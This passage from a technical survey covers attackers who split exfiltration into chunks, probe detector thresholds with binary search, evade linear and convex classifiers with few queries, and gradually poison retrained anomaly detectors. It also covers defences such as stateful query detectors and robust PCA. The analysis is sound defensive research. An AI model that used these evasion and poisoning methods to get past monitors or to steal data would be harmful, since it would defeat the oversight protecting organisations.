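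*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) considers retries in an audit game, where an auditor reviews suspicious actions afterwards. The auditor can warn a person whose action looks suspicious, and an attacker who gets a warning can back out before leaving any evidence. He might therefore keep trying until no warning comes. The paper proposes that once the auditor has sent a warning, she should keep using the audit probability that goes with it, even if a later attempt produces no warning. She can also flag people who repeat this pattern from one audit period to the next. Both measures require her to remember earlier attempts, which would serve no purpose in a single-round game.

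An attacker benefits from being able to split his goal into parts, even if he wants only one file. If the intruder in the upload example splits a 100 MB file into two 50 MB pieces and sends them an hour apart, he gets the whole file without any risk, with a delay of one hour.

Real attackers do split data in this way. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, describes sending data in fixed-size pieces as a possible way to avoid alerts on large transfers. It reports that the hacking group APT28 split archives of stolen files into pieces smaller than 1 MB, and that the malware AppleSeed divides files of about 16 MB or more. Ordinary software also splits large files, so the size of the pieces alone does not prove intent to evade detection. According to McCarthy et al. (2016), smuggling data out through DNS also suits small transfers over long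 periods. They note that this method was used by FrameworkPOS, malware involved in the theft of 56 million payment-card records from Home Depot.

MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for repeated transfers of the same size at regular intervals. The defender sets the minimum transfer size and the period over which to look for repetition. This catches a program that sends equal-sized chunks on a timer. An attacker who varied the size and timing would be harder to find but would still have to move the same amount of data.

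A single-round model usually assumes that the attacker already knows the detection rule, so learning cannot make him stronger than the model allows. The model has no comparable safeguard against an attacker who changes the rule by influencing the data used to retrain the detector.

### When more steps help the defender

Some attacks require several different actions, and failure at any one of them may end the attack. Suppose an intruder has to complete five stages, and the defender has an independent 30% chance of detecting him at each. He gets through all five unseen with probability

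0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

A model that covered only one stage would put the attacker's chance of completing the intrusion at 70%, four times his actual chance.

The defender gets this advantage only if her chances of detection at each stage are reasonably independent. An intruder using an administrator's stolen password may look normal at every stage for the same reason. If the detector either flags the misuse of that account or misses it throughout, his chance of getting through five stages could remain close to 70%. An alarm at the fifth stage also has little value if he copied the data at the fourth.

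More stages also mean more chances for false alarms. If the detector for each stage flags 5% of harmless activity, about 23% of harmless five-step sequences will trigger at least one alarm, again assuming independence. To reduce that to 5%, the defender would have to limit the false alarm rate at each stage to about 1%, which would probably lower her 30% chance of detection. A fair comparison between one stage and five must hold the total number of false alarms fixed.

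A defender who remembers earlier events can also combine signals too weak to justify an alarm on their own. In the upload example, honest users send an average of 5,000 MB over 100 hours. If hourly uploads are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about 290 MB. An intruder who replaced a user's traffic with a steady 70 MB an hour would send 7,000 MB, almost seven standard deviations above the average, without doing anything unusual in any one hour.

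*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) describes a single-round model that may overstate the risk for this reason. In the model, an auditor can investigate only some of the alerts about staff looking at medical records. In a test using access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a budget of 90 alerts, less than a quarter of the average number, was enough to deter every simulated attacker. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the rewards and penalties ad hoc, so this budget is not a recommendation for real hospitals.

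They also list a limitation that works in the auditor's favour. They treated every attack as instantaneous, which made the problem "a one-shot two-stage game". A real attack may last several audit cycles, giving the auditor time to stop it. If she had a 20% chance of catching an employee in each cycle, and he needed four cycles to finish, she would catch him 59% of the time.

Retries can cancel the defender's benefit from having many stages. If the intruder can start again after each failure without penalty, a 17% chance of completing all five stages becomes an 84% chance of doing so at least once in ten campaigns. He can also spread those campaigns across ten organisations, so that none sees his failures at the others unless they share information.

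### When one round is enough

A single-round model is adequate when the attacker commits one irreversible act, gets no useful feedback beforehand, and cannot divide his goal into smaller acts. A fraudster whose only chance to empty a bank account is a single transfer roughly meets these conditions. If he can send ten smaller payments instead, the bank needs a model that includes all ten. A single-round model can also be adequate for repeated attacks if every encounter is the same and the penalty for detection correctly reflects the future gains the attacker would lose.

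The single-round model understates the risk when the attacker can easily retry, when the damage from undetected actions adds up, or when the attacker can change the detector. It overstates the risk when an attack needs several steps and the defender has a good chance of stopping it before the harm occurs. Many intrusions include both kinds of activity. Suppose the intruder in the upload example has a 17% chance of getting through the five stages and, if he succeeds, takes 70 MB an hour for 100 hours. His expected haul is about 1,180 MB. The stages reduce the expected loss by more than four-fifths, but it is still 17 times the 70 MB in the single-round solution.

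Researchers have criticised the single-round assumption. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) objects that an early game for deciding which alerts to investigate "considers only a single time slot", and finds the same limitation in a later improvement on it. Both games also require the defender to choose her priorities before seeing any alerts. Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games*, call two-stage Stackelberg models of security "clearly simplistic". They point out that after a real attack, the defender can patch the weakness and rebuild the affected machines, and the attacker can respond by exploiting another weakness.

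Laszka and colleagues describe the two-stage model as the shortest case of a stochastic game, in which the players act repeatedly and their actions change the situation they face next. Longer versions can represent patching, recovery and further attacks, but they are hard to solve even with relatively few possible situations. They therefore recommend more specialised models that use a particular system's structure, such as which machines are connected and which the attacker has already compromised.

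## Attackers who probe the detector to learn its limits

The intruder in the upload example knew the detector's rule from the start. An intruder who does not know the rule can send test inputs and watch how the defender reacts. Researchers call this probing. Even a yes-or-no reaction helps him, because it shows which side of the detector's limit the input fell on.

Suppose the detector has a fixed threshold somewhere between 0 and 100 MB and blocks any upload above it. The intruder sends 50 MB. If the upload goes through, the threshold is between 50 and 100 MB; otherwise it is between 0 and 50 MB. He then tries the middle of the remaining interval. Each upload halves the interval, so after *n* uploads it is 2^*n* times narrower. Seven uploads locate the threshold to within 0.8 MB, and ten to within 0.1 MB. No method can guarantee a faster search, because *n* yes-or-no answers have only 2^*n*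 possible combinations.

With two features, the limit is a curve instead of a single number, and with more features it is a surface. Halving along one line finds only one point on that surface. Mapping the whole surface is usually impractical, since a grid with ten values for each of ten features has ten billion cells, but the attacker needs only one input that gets through and still does most of what he wants.

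### The cheapest input that gets through

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a useful input that the detector does not flag. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam message that sells best, and every change makes it less useful to him. He starts with one input that the detector flags and one that it doesn't, and he can submit any other input to see whether the detector flags it. He wants the most useful input that the detector does not flag, or one that is only slightly less useful. Lowd and Meek count a detector as vulnerable if the number of queries grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the problem.

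They studied linear detectors, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag any input whose total passes a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. If the features are continuous and the attacker's costs add up across features, he can get as close as he likes to the minimum cost with polynomially many queries. He finds a point near the boundary by changing one feature at a time until the detector's decision changes, then uses binary search along each feature to measure its weight. The best disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

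Features that are either present or absent, such as words in a message, make the detector harder to understand but not much harder to evade. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the detector's output is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. But if all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the attacker can still efficiently find a way to evade detection with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

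They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker added or removed words from a list. With lists of 1,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 9,000 to 25,000 queries. With 23,000 dictionary words, the median was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. The typical disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict.

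A spammer with his own test account can send himself thousands of messages, but an intruder who gets one verdict an hour would need more than a year to make 9,000 queries. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected attackers with knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

### Convex detectors

Most anomaly detectors are not linear, but many have a convex region on one side of the boundary. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A detector that flags everything outside a sphere around typical behaviour has a convex normal region, and so does one that fits a bell-shaped distribution and flags improbable events. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the earlier results to all detectors of this kind. Its algorithms search directly for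 an undetected input close to the attacker's preferred one, without reconstructing the boundary.

The easier case is a convex flagged region. Suppose the attacker wants to stay close to his ideal input and measures distance from it as a weighted sum of his changes. All the inputs within a given distance then form a diamond around the ideal input. With *D* features, the diamond has 2*D* corners. If the detector flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags everything inside the diamond too, so he has to look farther away. If one corner gets through, he can look for a closer input that also does. He narrows down the minimum distance by binary search, with at most 2*D* queries at each step.

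If the attacker needs *L* halvings, this search takes at most 2*DL* queries. A more careful search needs on the order of *L* + √*L* × *D* queries, and Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs at least *L* or *D* queries, whichever is larger, to guarantee success.

When the normal region is the convex one, as in the sphere example, checking the corners is not enough, because the best undetected input for the attacker may lie in the middle of a face. The attacker can instead sample random points inside the normal region and repeatedly cut away parts that cannot contain that input. This takes on the order of *D*^5 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

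The number of queries needed also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is the straight-line distance from his ideal input and the flagged region is convex, the number must grow exponentially with *D*. The table applies the bounds to a detector with 20 features and an attacker who wants to come within 10% of the minimum cost. In the first row, he knows that minimum to within a factor of 100, so he needs six halvings.

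| Convex region | Attacker's cost | Bound on queries | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Weighted sum of changes | At most 2*DL* | 240 |
| Normal | Weighted sum of changes | On the order of *D*^5 | 3.2 million, before constants and logarithms |
| Flagged | Straight-line distance | At least 5.76^((*D*−2)/2) | 7 million |

The middle row fits typical anomaly detectors best. It is an upper bound for one method, so a real attacker might need far fewer queries. The last row is a true minimum, but only for the worst detector of its type. The results in all three rows apply to a detector that never changes and always gives the same input the same verdict, and to an attacker who can submit any combination of features. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real queries may be noisy or only partly observable, and that the attacker has to turn each combination into a working email or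 connection.

### Estimating a randomised rule

A randomised threshold defeats the halving search, because an upload that passes in one hour may trigger an inspection in the next. The attacker can still repeat the same upload and count the inspections. If the true probability of inspection is *p*, then after *n* independent observations his estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To be 95% confident of an estimate within five percentage points, he needs about

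*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05².

This comes to 385 observations if *p* is 50%, 323 if it is 30%, and 163 if it is 12%. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes 25 times as many. Halving the attacker's uncertainty takes four times as many observations here, but only one more when the threshold is fixed.

Collecting the 323 observations would also be dangerous. At a 30% inspection rate, they would include about 97 inspections. An intruder who loses his access at the first inspection would almost certainly lose it long before he finished. An attacker could reach this precision only if he had many spare accounts or could watch other people being inspected.

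In the zero-sum game of Petrova and colleagues, the defender's guarantee would still hold despite these observations, because it already allows for an attacker who knows the rule. An intruder who steals repeatedly most wants to know the largest upload that never triggers an inspection, about 70 MB in the example. This limit is hard to find by experiment because the defender inspects a 71 MB upload only 1.3% of the time. The intruder would need about 230 uploads of that size for a 95% chance of seeing at least one inspection.

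An attacker's estimation errors can hurt the defender in games that are not zero-sum. The defender's best mixed strategy often leaves the attacker exactly indifferent between two options, on the assumption that he will choose the one she prefers, so a small error in his estimate of her strategy can lead him to choose the other. Muthukumar (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, proves that the standard randomised solution is not robust in such games when the attacker has only a finite number of observations, and proposes alternatives that are. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), an analysis of attackers who reverse-engineer a classifier found that the defender should tend either to randomise uniformly, ignoring the classifier's accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

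Defenders can also make the detector's replies less useful to the attacker. Some online classifiers return a confidence score along with the verdict, and the attacker can use changes in the score to judge whether he is getting closer to the boundary. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* analyses a classifier that adds random noise to every query. The protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the variations the attacker makes to guide his search. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) describes a way to alter the scores to mislead the search. On a standard set of small images, a classifier with this defence was still right 80.6% of the time under an attack with 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence. Altering scores offers little protection if the attacker uses only the verdicts.

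### Defenders who learn from attacks

Repetition also gives the defender information, because she can observe which targets attackers choose even though she may not know their priorities. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, the defender does the probing. She tries different randomized deployments of her guards and infers an attacker's priorities from his responses. The number of trials she needs is polynomial in the size of the game.

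That approach suits a single attacker whose priorities stay the same. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) lets a different type of attacker appear in every round, in the worst possible order for the defender. She knows which types exist but not which will come next. In the example of the analyst and two servers, one intruder might want payroll data from server A and the next might want designs from server B. Each attacker observes her current inspection probabilities and plays his best response, and then she may change them.

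Balcan and colleagues measure her performance by *regret*, the difference between her total payoff and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same attackers. Suppose there are *T* rounds, *n* targets and *k* types of attacker. If she learns each attacker's type after the attack, her regret grows no faster than

√(*T* *n*² *k* log(*nk*)).

If she learns only which target he chose, the bound is on the order of *T*^(2/3) *nk* log^(1/3)(*nk*). Both bounds grow more slowly than *T*, so her average regret per round approaches zero.

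The proof reduces an infinite choice of strategies to a finite one. For each type of attacker, the possible inspection probabilities divide into regions within which he always picks the same target. Where every type's choice is fixed, the defender's payoff changes linearly, so she only has to consider the corners of each region. A standard learning algorithm then shifts towards the corners that would have done well in earlier rounds. If she sees only which target was attacked, and not the attacker's type, she also uses some rounds for experiments to estimate how common each type is.

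These bounds describe how regret grows, and they guarantee little over realistic periods. With ten targets and three types, payoffs between −1 and 1, and the unstated constant in the bounds set to 1, the first bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 100,000 rounds, and the second only after about 90 million. A defender might do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The bounds also depend on her knowing the possible types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the set of types is unrestricted, regret can grow in proportion to *T* whatever she does. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) proposes a more efficient algorithm for an unknown sequence of attackers.

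Attackers in Balcan and colleagues' model care only about the current round. An attacker who plans to return might instead raid server B for a month, although he wants A, so that the analyst moves her inspections to B. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study this kind of deception in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. They reduce the problem to one with short-sighted attackers, provided that the defender's learning method can tolerate some misleading responses. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* makes a related criticism of models of human attackers that were learned from past attacks but did not account for how attackers would adapt to their successes and failures.

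### Detectors that remember queries

If an attacker needs thousands of probes, the probes themselves form an unusual pattern. A detector that judges each input separately misses this pattern, but one that stores past inputs may find it.

Researchers developed this idea mainly for online image classifiers. Attackers try to make *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the classifier labels wrongly. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals has to submit a long series of nearly identical images, which honest users seldom do, and use the replies to guide the changes.

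In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that keeps each account's recent queries. It stores each image as 256 numbers, produced by a neural network trained to give similar images similar numbers. For a new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and flags the account if that average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger the detector.

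In tests, two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,000 and triggered 6,377. If each detection closes an account, the attacker must open hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one successful image. Both attacks averaged one detection every 51 queries, which is about as fast as this detector can react, since it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each detection.

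Chen and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the detector and transformed their queries to look less alike. The transformations made the replies less informative, so the attacker often needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch the attack. At the milder setting, one of the two attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average with every image transformation they tried. The detector offers no protection against an attacker who develops an image offline on a substitute classifier and submits only the result.

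*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across all accounts, so opening a new account does not help the attacker. It turns pieces of each image into hashes, short codes that cannot practically be reversed, and keeps a small set of them as a fingerprint. Similar images share many hashes. If a new fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one, the system rejects the query. It does not reset after a rejection, so it keeps rejecting later matching queries. It clears the stored fingerprints every day or two.

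Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested within two to six queries, and the fifth within 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in those four attacks and reduced the success rate of persistent attackers to zero. The 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of the queries, but this figure is a poor measure of how well it recognises similar images, because one detection in every 51 queries is already just under 2%. The 2022 version of *Blacklight* extends the method to text classification.

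Researchers dispute how well these defences hold against attackers who adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) denies in its title that they are secure. One likely weakness is that a rejection reveals that the attacker's query was too similar to an earlier one. He can therefore probe the similarity limit much as he would probe an upload threshold, and then keep his queries just far enough apart.

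Tightening the limit does not solve this, because honest users also submit similar inputs, such as several photographs of the same scene, and a tighter limit flags more of them by mistake. Designers had mostly settled this trade-off between detection and false positives by trial and error. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on the detection rate of such systems that reflect the trade-off.

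It is also unclear how much of this carries over to intrusion detection. Storing past queries works well when the attacker needs thousands of similar inputs. The intruder who looks for an upload threshold needs only seven uploads, all of different sizes, so a detector that raises an alert after 50 similar queries would never catch him.

### Attackers who cannot see the verdict

The query counts assume that the attacker learns each verdict. Spammers can often learn it by checking whether a message reached their own inbox. In a company network, however, an alarm usually goes to an analyst and the upload continues. If nothing happens, the intruder doesn't know whether the detector missed him, the analyst hasn't read the alert yet, or she is watching him.

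Suppose the analysts visibly react to a random 20% of alarms, and the intruder thinks 50 MB is equally likely to be above or below a fixed threshold. An upload of that size that draws no reaction only lowers the probability that 50 MB is above the threshold from 50% to 44%. He needs 14 such uploads to be 95% sure that the size is safe, whereas one would be enough if he saw the detector's verdict immediately. The seven-step search could therefore take close to 100 uploads. If alarms never led to a visible reaction, he would learn nothing about the threshold from his uploads.

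Staying silent also gives the intruder time to take more data. If 50 MB is above the threshold, he makes five uploads on average before anyone visibly reacts, and up to 250 MB may have left by then. As a compromise for online services, Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which query exposed him. Blacklight instead rejects queries immediately, which withholds the reply the attacker wanted but reveals that he has been detected. Immediate rejection makes more sense when a single success does serious harm, and waiting when each query does little harm but the information is valuable.

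An attacker who fears detection must also search differently. Suppose he wants to find a threshold between 1 and 100 MB to the nearest megabyte. If alarms have no consequences for him, seven uploads are enough, though about half of them may set one off. If he can survive two alarms, he can move up in large steps until the first alarm and then in single megabytes, which takes at most 14 uploads. If he can survive only one, he has to go up a megabyte at a time and may need 100 uploads. If he cannot survive any, he never learns the exact limit, only that certain sizes have been safe so far. A slow search is less of a burden when every test upload also carries stolen files.

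Nelson and colleagues leave secrecy out of their analysis, though they say that many real attackers would need it. Their method also starts from the attack the intruder most wants to carry out, which makes his intentions easier to guess. An intruder might avoid this risk by buying a copy of the detection software and testing it on his own machines. He could then learn which features it uses, but probably not the thresholds it has fitted to the victim's traffic.

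What the intruder learns may also go out of date. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful tomorrow if the filter were frequently retrained. Nightly retraining would force the intruder to repeat part of his search, but it would also let his uploads influence the next day's threshold.

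## Attackers who shift what a retrained detector counts as normal

An intruder can shift the limits of a detector that learns from the traffic it receives, whereas he can only find the limits of a fixed one. In the five-day theft, Monday's 200 MB upload became part of the data used to classify Tuesday's traffic. An intruder can repeat this kind of poisoning every day by sending traffic that the detector accepts, without tampering with the detector or its stored data.

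### Why detectors keep learning

Normal behaviour changes as people join projects and companies install new software, which researchers call *concept drift*. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that even subtle shifts in benign traffic often sharply increase false positives, so a detector that is never retrained can soon become useless. Attackers also change their methods, and *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial.

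*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways defenders can update a detector: retraining it from scratch on each new batch of data, adjusting the existing model in small steps, and generating labels automatically when people have labelled too little of the new data.

Since nobody can check every new event by hand, a simple precaution is to train only on events that the detector classifies as normal. This keeps blatant attacks out of the training data, but it assumes that every event classified as normal is harmless.

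### A detector with a moving centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector of this kind that is simple enough for exact results. It stores *n* past events as points whose coordinates are the events' features. The centre is the average of these points, and the detector flags any new event farther than a fixed distance *r* from it. The detector adds each accepted event to its data and recalculates the centre. It discards flagged events.

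The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point that now lies outside the limit. He knows the centre and *r*. The detector discards any point further than *r* from the centre, so he moves the centre furthest toward his target by placing each preparatory point exactly *r* from the centre, in the target's direction.

Suppose each accepted point replaces a randomly chosen old one. On average the old point lies at the centre and the new one lies *r* away, so the swap moves the centre by *r*/*n*. The limit moves with it, and the attacker puts his next point at the new edge. After *i* points, the expected displacement, measured in units of *r*, is

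*D* = *i*/*n*.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps satisfies

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

so the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph had shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially in this case, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof.

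A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a detector stores 100 of one user's daily upload totals, which average 20 MB, and flags any day whose total is more than 30 MB from the average. An intruder on the user's computer raises each day's total to the highest amount the detector accepts, which is 50 MB on the first day. The table shows how many days the intruder needs before the detector accepts a larger total.

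| Upload he wants accepted | Displacement needed | Detector drops a random old day | Detector drops the oldest day | Detector keeps every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 MB | 0.2 | 20 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 80 MB | 1 | 100 days | 70 days | 173 days |
| 140 MB | 3 | 300 days | about 170 days | more than 5 years |

Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent to their linear case. The centre's displacement does grow linearly in the long run, but a direct calculation gives a speed of about 2*r*/*n*, twice that of the linear case. The centre moves faster because the oldest points, which date from before the attack or early in it, are the ones that slow it most.

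Keeping all the data protects the detector well against large displacements but hardly at all against small ones. It also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

The intruder can use stolen files as the preparatory uploads. In the example with random replacement, he takes about 4,500 MB in 100 days, instead of the 3,000 MB he would take if the detector never retrained. Over 200 days, he takes about 12,000 MB instead of 6,000 MB.

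Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector in which each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it, using 100 stored points and 2 to 100 features. The displacement grew linearly, and with many features it grew faster than under the simpler rules. The old and new points nearly cancel out only if they are close together, and when points are spread over many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

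They also tested the rule on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. The detector stored 250 requests and described each by the three-byte sequences in it. The attacker, who controlled all the new data, got it to accept examples of 20 real exploits after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The centre moved about half as fast as *i*/*n*, partly because real requests could only approximate the ideal attack points.

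### When honest traffic limits the displacement

An attacker rarely supplies all of a detector's new data. Suppose a share *ν* of the new points comes from him and the rest comes from honest users, whose average has not changed. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that updates its centre as a running average. With the centre displaced by *D*, each attack point pushes it outward by 1/*n*, and each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when

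*ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, or *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*).

The expected displacement rises toward this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack continues. An intruder who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 of the radius on average, and one who supplies 20% can move it by at most 0.25. In the upload example, raising the total on a random fifth of days would eventually lift the limit from 50 MB to about 57.5 MB. The number of stored points affects how quickly the displacement approaches its maximum, but not the maximum itself.

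The formula implies that the attacker must control more than *D*/(1 + *D*) of the data to reach a target a distance *D* beyond the limit. For the 20 exploits, *D* ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 of the radius, so the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the exploits required at least 13%.

Simulated attacks on the same web traffic agreed with these predictions. For the most distant exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the data but succeeded at 16%. For the closest exploit, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% but succeeded at 6%.

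How hard it is to reach 15% depends on whose data the detector learns from. On a busy public website, generating that much traffic would be expensive. But an intruder who has taken over one employee's laptop may easily produce 15% of its uploads, and a detector fitted to that employee alone would learn from all of them. If the detector pooled the uploads of 200 similar employees, the intruder's share would fall below 0.1%. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that pooling across organisations has a drawback, because an attacker who can obtain the shared detector can test an intrusion against it beforehand.

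The formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, but if the centre moves far enough, some honest points fall outside the limit. In the upload example, a centre of 45 MB would make the detector flag honest days below 15 MB. Those days would no longer pull the centre back, so the attack would speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the false-positive rate and switching off updates when it passes a set level, *α*. The bound on the expected displacement then becomes

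(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)).

With *ν* at 5% and *α* at 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the original bound changes little. In the experiments, the detector started with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an *α* of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless shutdowns.

A more serious limitation is that the bounds assume the honest users' average does not change, although defenders retrain because it drifts. A real defender who sees the centre move has to decide whether the honest average has moved too.

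### Poisoning a detector of network-wide traffic

Some detectors learn which quantities normally vary together. One method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. If each data point records the traffic on every link of an internet provider's network at one moment, a few of these directions may capture most of the normal variation. The detector ignores variation in those directions and raises an alarm when the remaining variation is too large.

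Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested poisoning against a detector of this type and developed a defence. Their attacker plans to flood a target with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. He first adds extra traffic while the detector is collecting training data, so that the later flood will resemble variation the detector has learned to ignore.

Suppose a network has two independent links, with a traffic variance of 100 on link A and 25 on link B, and the detector treats the direction of greatest variation as normal. It therefore ignores changes on A and checks B. An attacker who adds 33 units of traffic to B during a random tenth of the measurements raises its variance by about 100, to about 125. After retraining, the detector ignores B, so a flood there no longer triggers an alarm, but ordinary changes on A may. The extra traffic has to vary, because a constant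 amount would leave the variance unchanged.

Adding that much at once might set off the existing detector, so the attacker can instead start with small additions and increase them after each retraining. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* finds that gradual poisoning needs much less added traffic than the quick version and takes only moderately longer, so an attacker who can wait a few more retraining periods is harder to notice.

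The ANTIDOTE defence replaces PCA with a more robust way of finding the main directions of variation. A minority of extreme values cannot change a robust statistic much. In the two-link example, the attacker's additions multiply the variance on link B by five, but they raise a robust measure of spread, the median distance from the median, by only about 14%. Link A keeps the larger spread, so the detector still checks B. In the experiments, the robust detector resisted poisoning and had a much lower false-positive rate on poisoned data than the original. Keeping more principal components did not help.

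These attacks take more preparation than disguising a single intrusion. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues studied neural networks that detect attacks on physical processes. They explain that it is hard to do significant physical damage without being detected by such a network, so an attacker who wants to maximise the damage might first make the effort to change what the network has learned.

### What the defences cost when behaviour really changes

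The simplest defence is to store more data, which reduces the influence of each point. Doubling *n* doubles the time an attacker needs to reach a given displacement, but it also doubles the time the detector needs to follow a legitimate change in the data.

The centre moves at a speed proportional to its distance from the new points. When honest behaviour drifts steadily, the centre follows at some lag *L*. An attacker who supplies all the data can keep the new points a distance *r* from the centre, and so move it *r*/*L* times as fast as the honest drift. In the upload example, if the defender accepts a lag of 3 MB and *r* is 30 MB, the attacker can move the centre ten times as fast. The number of stored points cancels out of this ratio. The defender can lower the ratio only by accepting a larger lag or reducing *r*, and both cause more false alarms.

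Retraining less often limits an attacker but has a similar drawback. Barreno and colleagues analyse a version of the moving-centre detector that retrains in rounds and has no honest data. To move the centre by five radii, the attacker needs at least 3,125 points if the detector retrains six times, 198 if it retrains ten times, and 59 if it retrains a hundred times. He cannot move it by more than one radius per round, however many points he sends. A defender who retrains every month instead of every night therefore limits the speed of an attack, but she may spend weeks dealing with false alarms after an office adopts new software.

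Robust statistics help more against an attacker who controls a small share of the data. Suppose daily uploads follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the detector's limit gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who controls 20% of the data can eventually move the average by about 0.82σ, but the median by only about 0.32σ. However, the median needs over 50% more data to be as accurate as the average, and it responds late to a sudden change. If a user's uploads jump to a new level that the detector still accepts, the average of the last 100 days starts to rise at once, while the median barely moves until about half of those days are at the new level.

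The defender can also clean the data before training on it. Kloft and Laskov describe a method that trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards events that some of them flag as anomalous. It removed small numbers of attacks that had ended up in the data by accident. But an attacker who knew the small models could send only events that none of them flags. The method would also tend to discard the first examples of a legitimate change in normal behavior, because they also differ from the older data.

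This problem already affects the basic detector, which learns only from events it accepts. If an employee starts a project and uploads 90 MB every day, the detector flags every upload and doesn't adjust unless someone intervenes. But the intruder who raises his uploads gradually can reach 80 MB within 100 days without triggering an alarm.

Another defence is to check each retrained detector against data that the attacker cannot influence. Barreno and colleagues propose a test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points that resemble them. If the new detector misses far more of these than it should, someone may have poisoned it. They presented the idea as speculative. The test can miss poisoning that prepares for an intrusion unlike any in the set, and the defender has to keep the set up to date. If she instead compares the detector with a trusted old version, she will see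 that the centre has moved but not why, since an employee with a new job could move it in the same way as a thief.

Switching off updates when false positives rise has the same difficulty, since ordinary drift raises them too. The detector could stop learning when updates are most needed. An attacker might even cause enough disturbance to stop the updates, then let ordinary drift fill the analysts' queue with false alarms. The defender also needs reliable labels for some recent traffic to measure the false-positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data in a cache, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. This allows a better estimate of the rate and gives analysts time to remove anything suspicious, but it delays learning by as long as the data is held.

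### Newer detectors that update themselves

Recent work on intrusion detection focuses on drift, but some of it encounters the same weakness. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a system that searches for intrusions in a computer's provenance graph, a record of how its programs, files and connections affect one another. The system is designed to keep learning as the computer's normal activity changes. The paper reports that simply adding incremental learning to an anomaly detector of this type made it worse at detecting intrusions.

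A common way to stop a model from forgetting old behaviour is to replay selected past data during training. *METANOIA* points out that relying on clean data for this is circular, because a system that could already tell which of the selected data were malicious would not need the detection steps that follow. Some earlier systems avoided the problem by asking people for guidance, which again takes up analysts' time.

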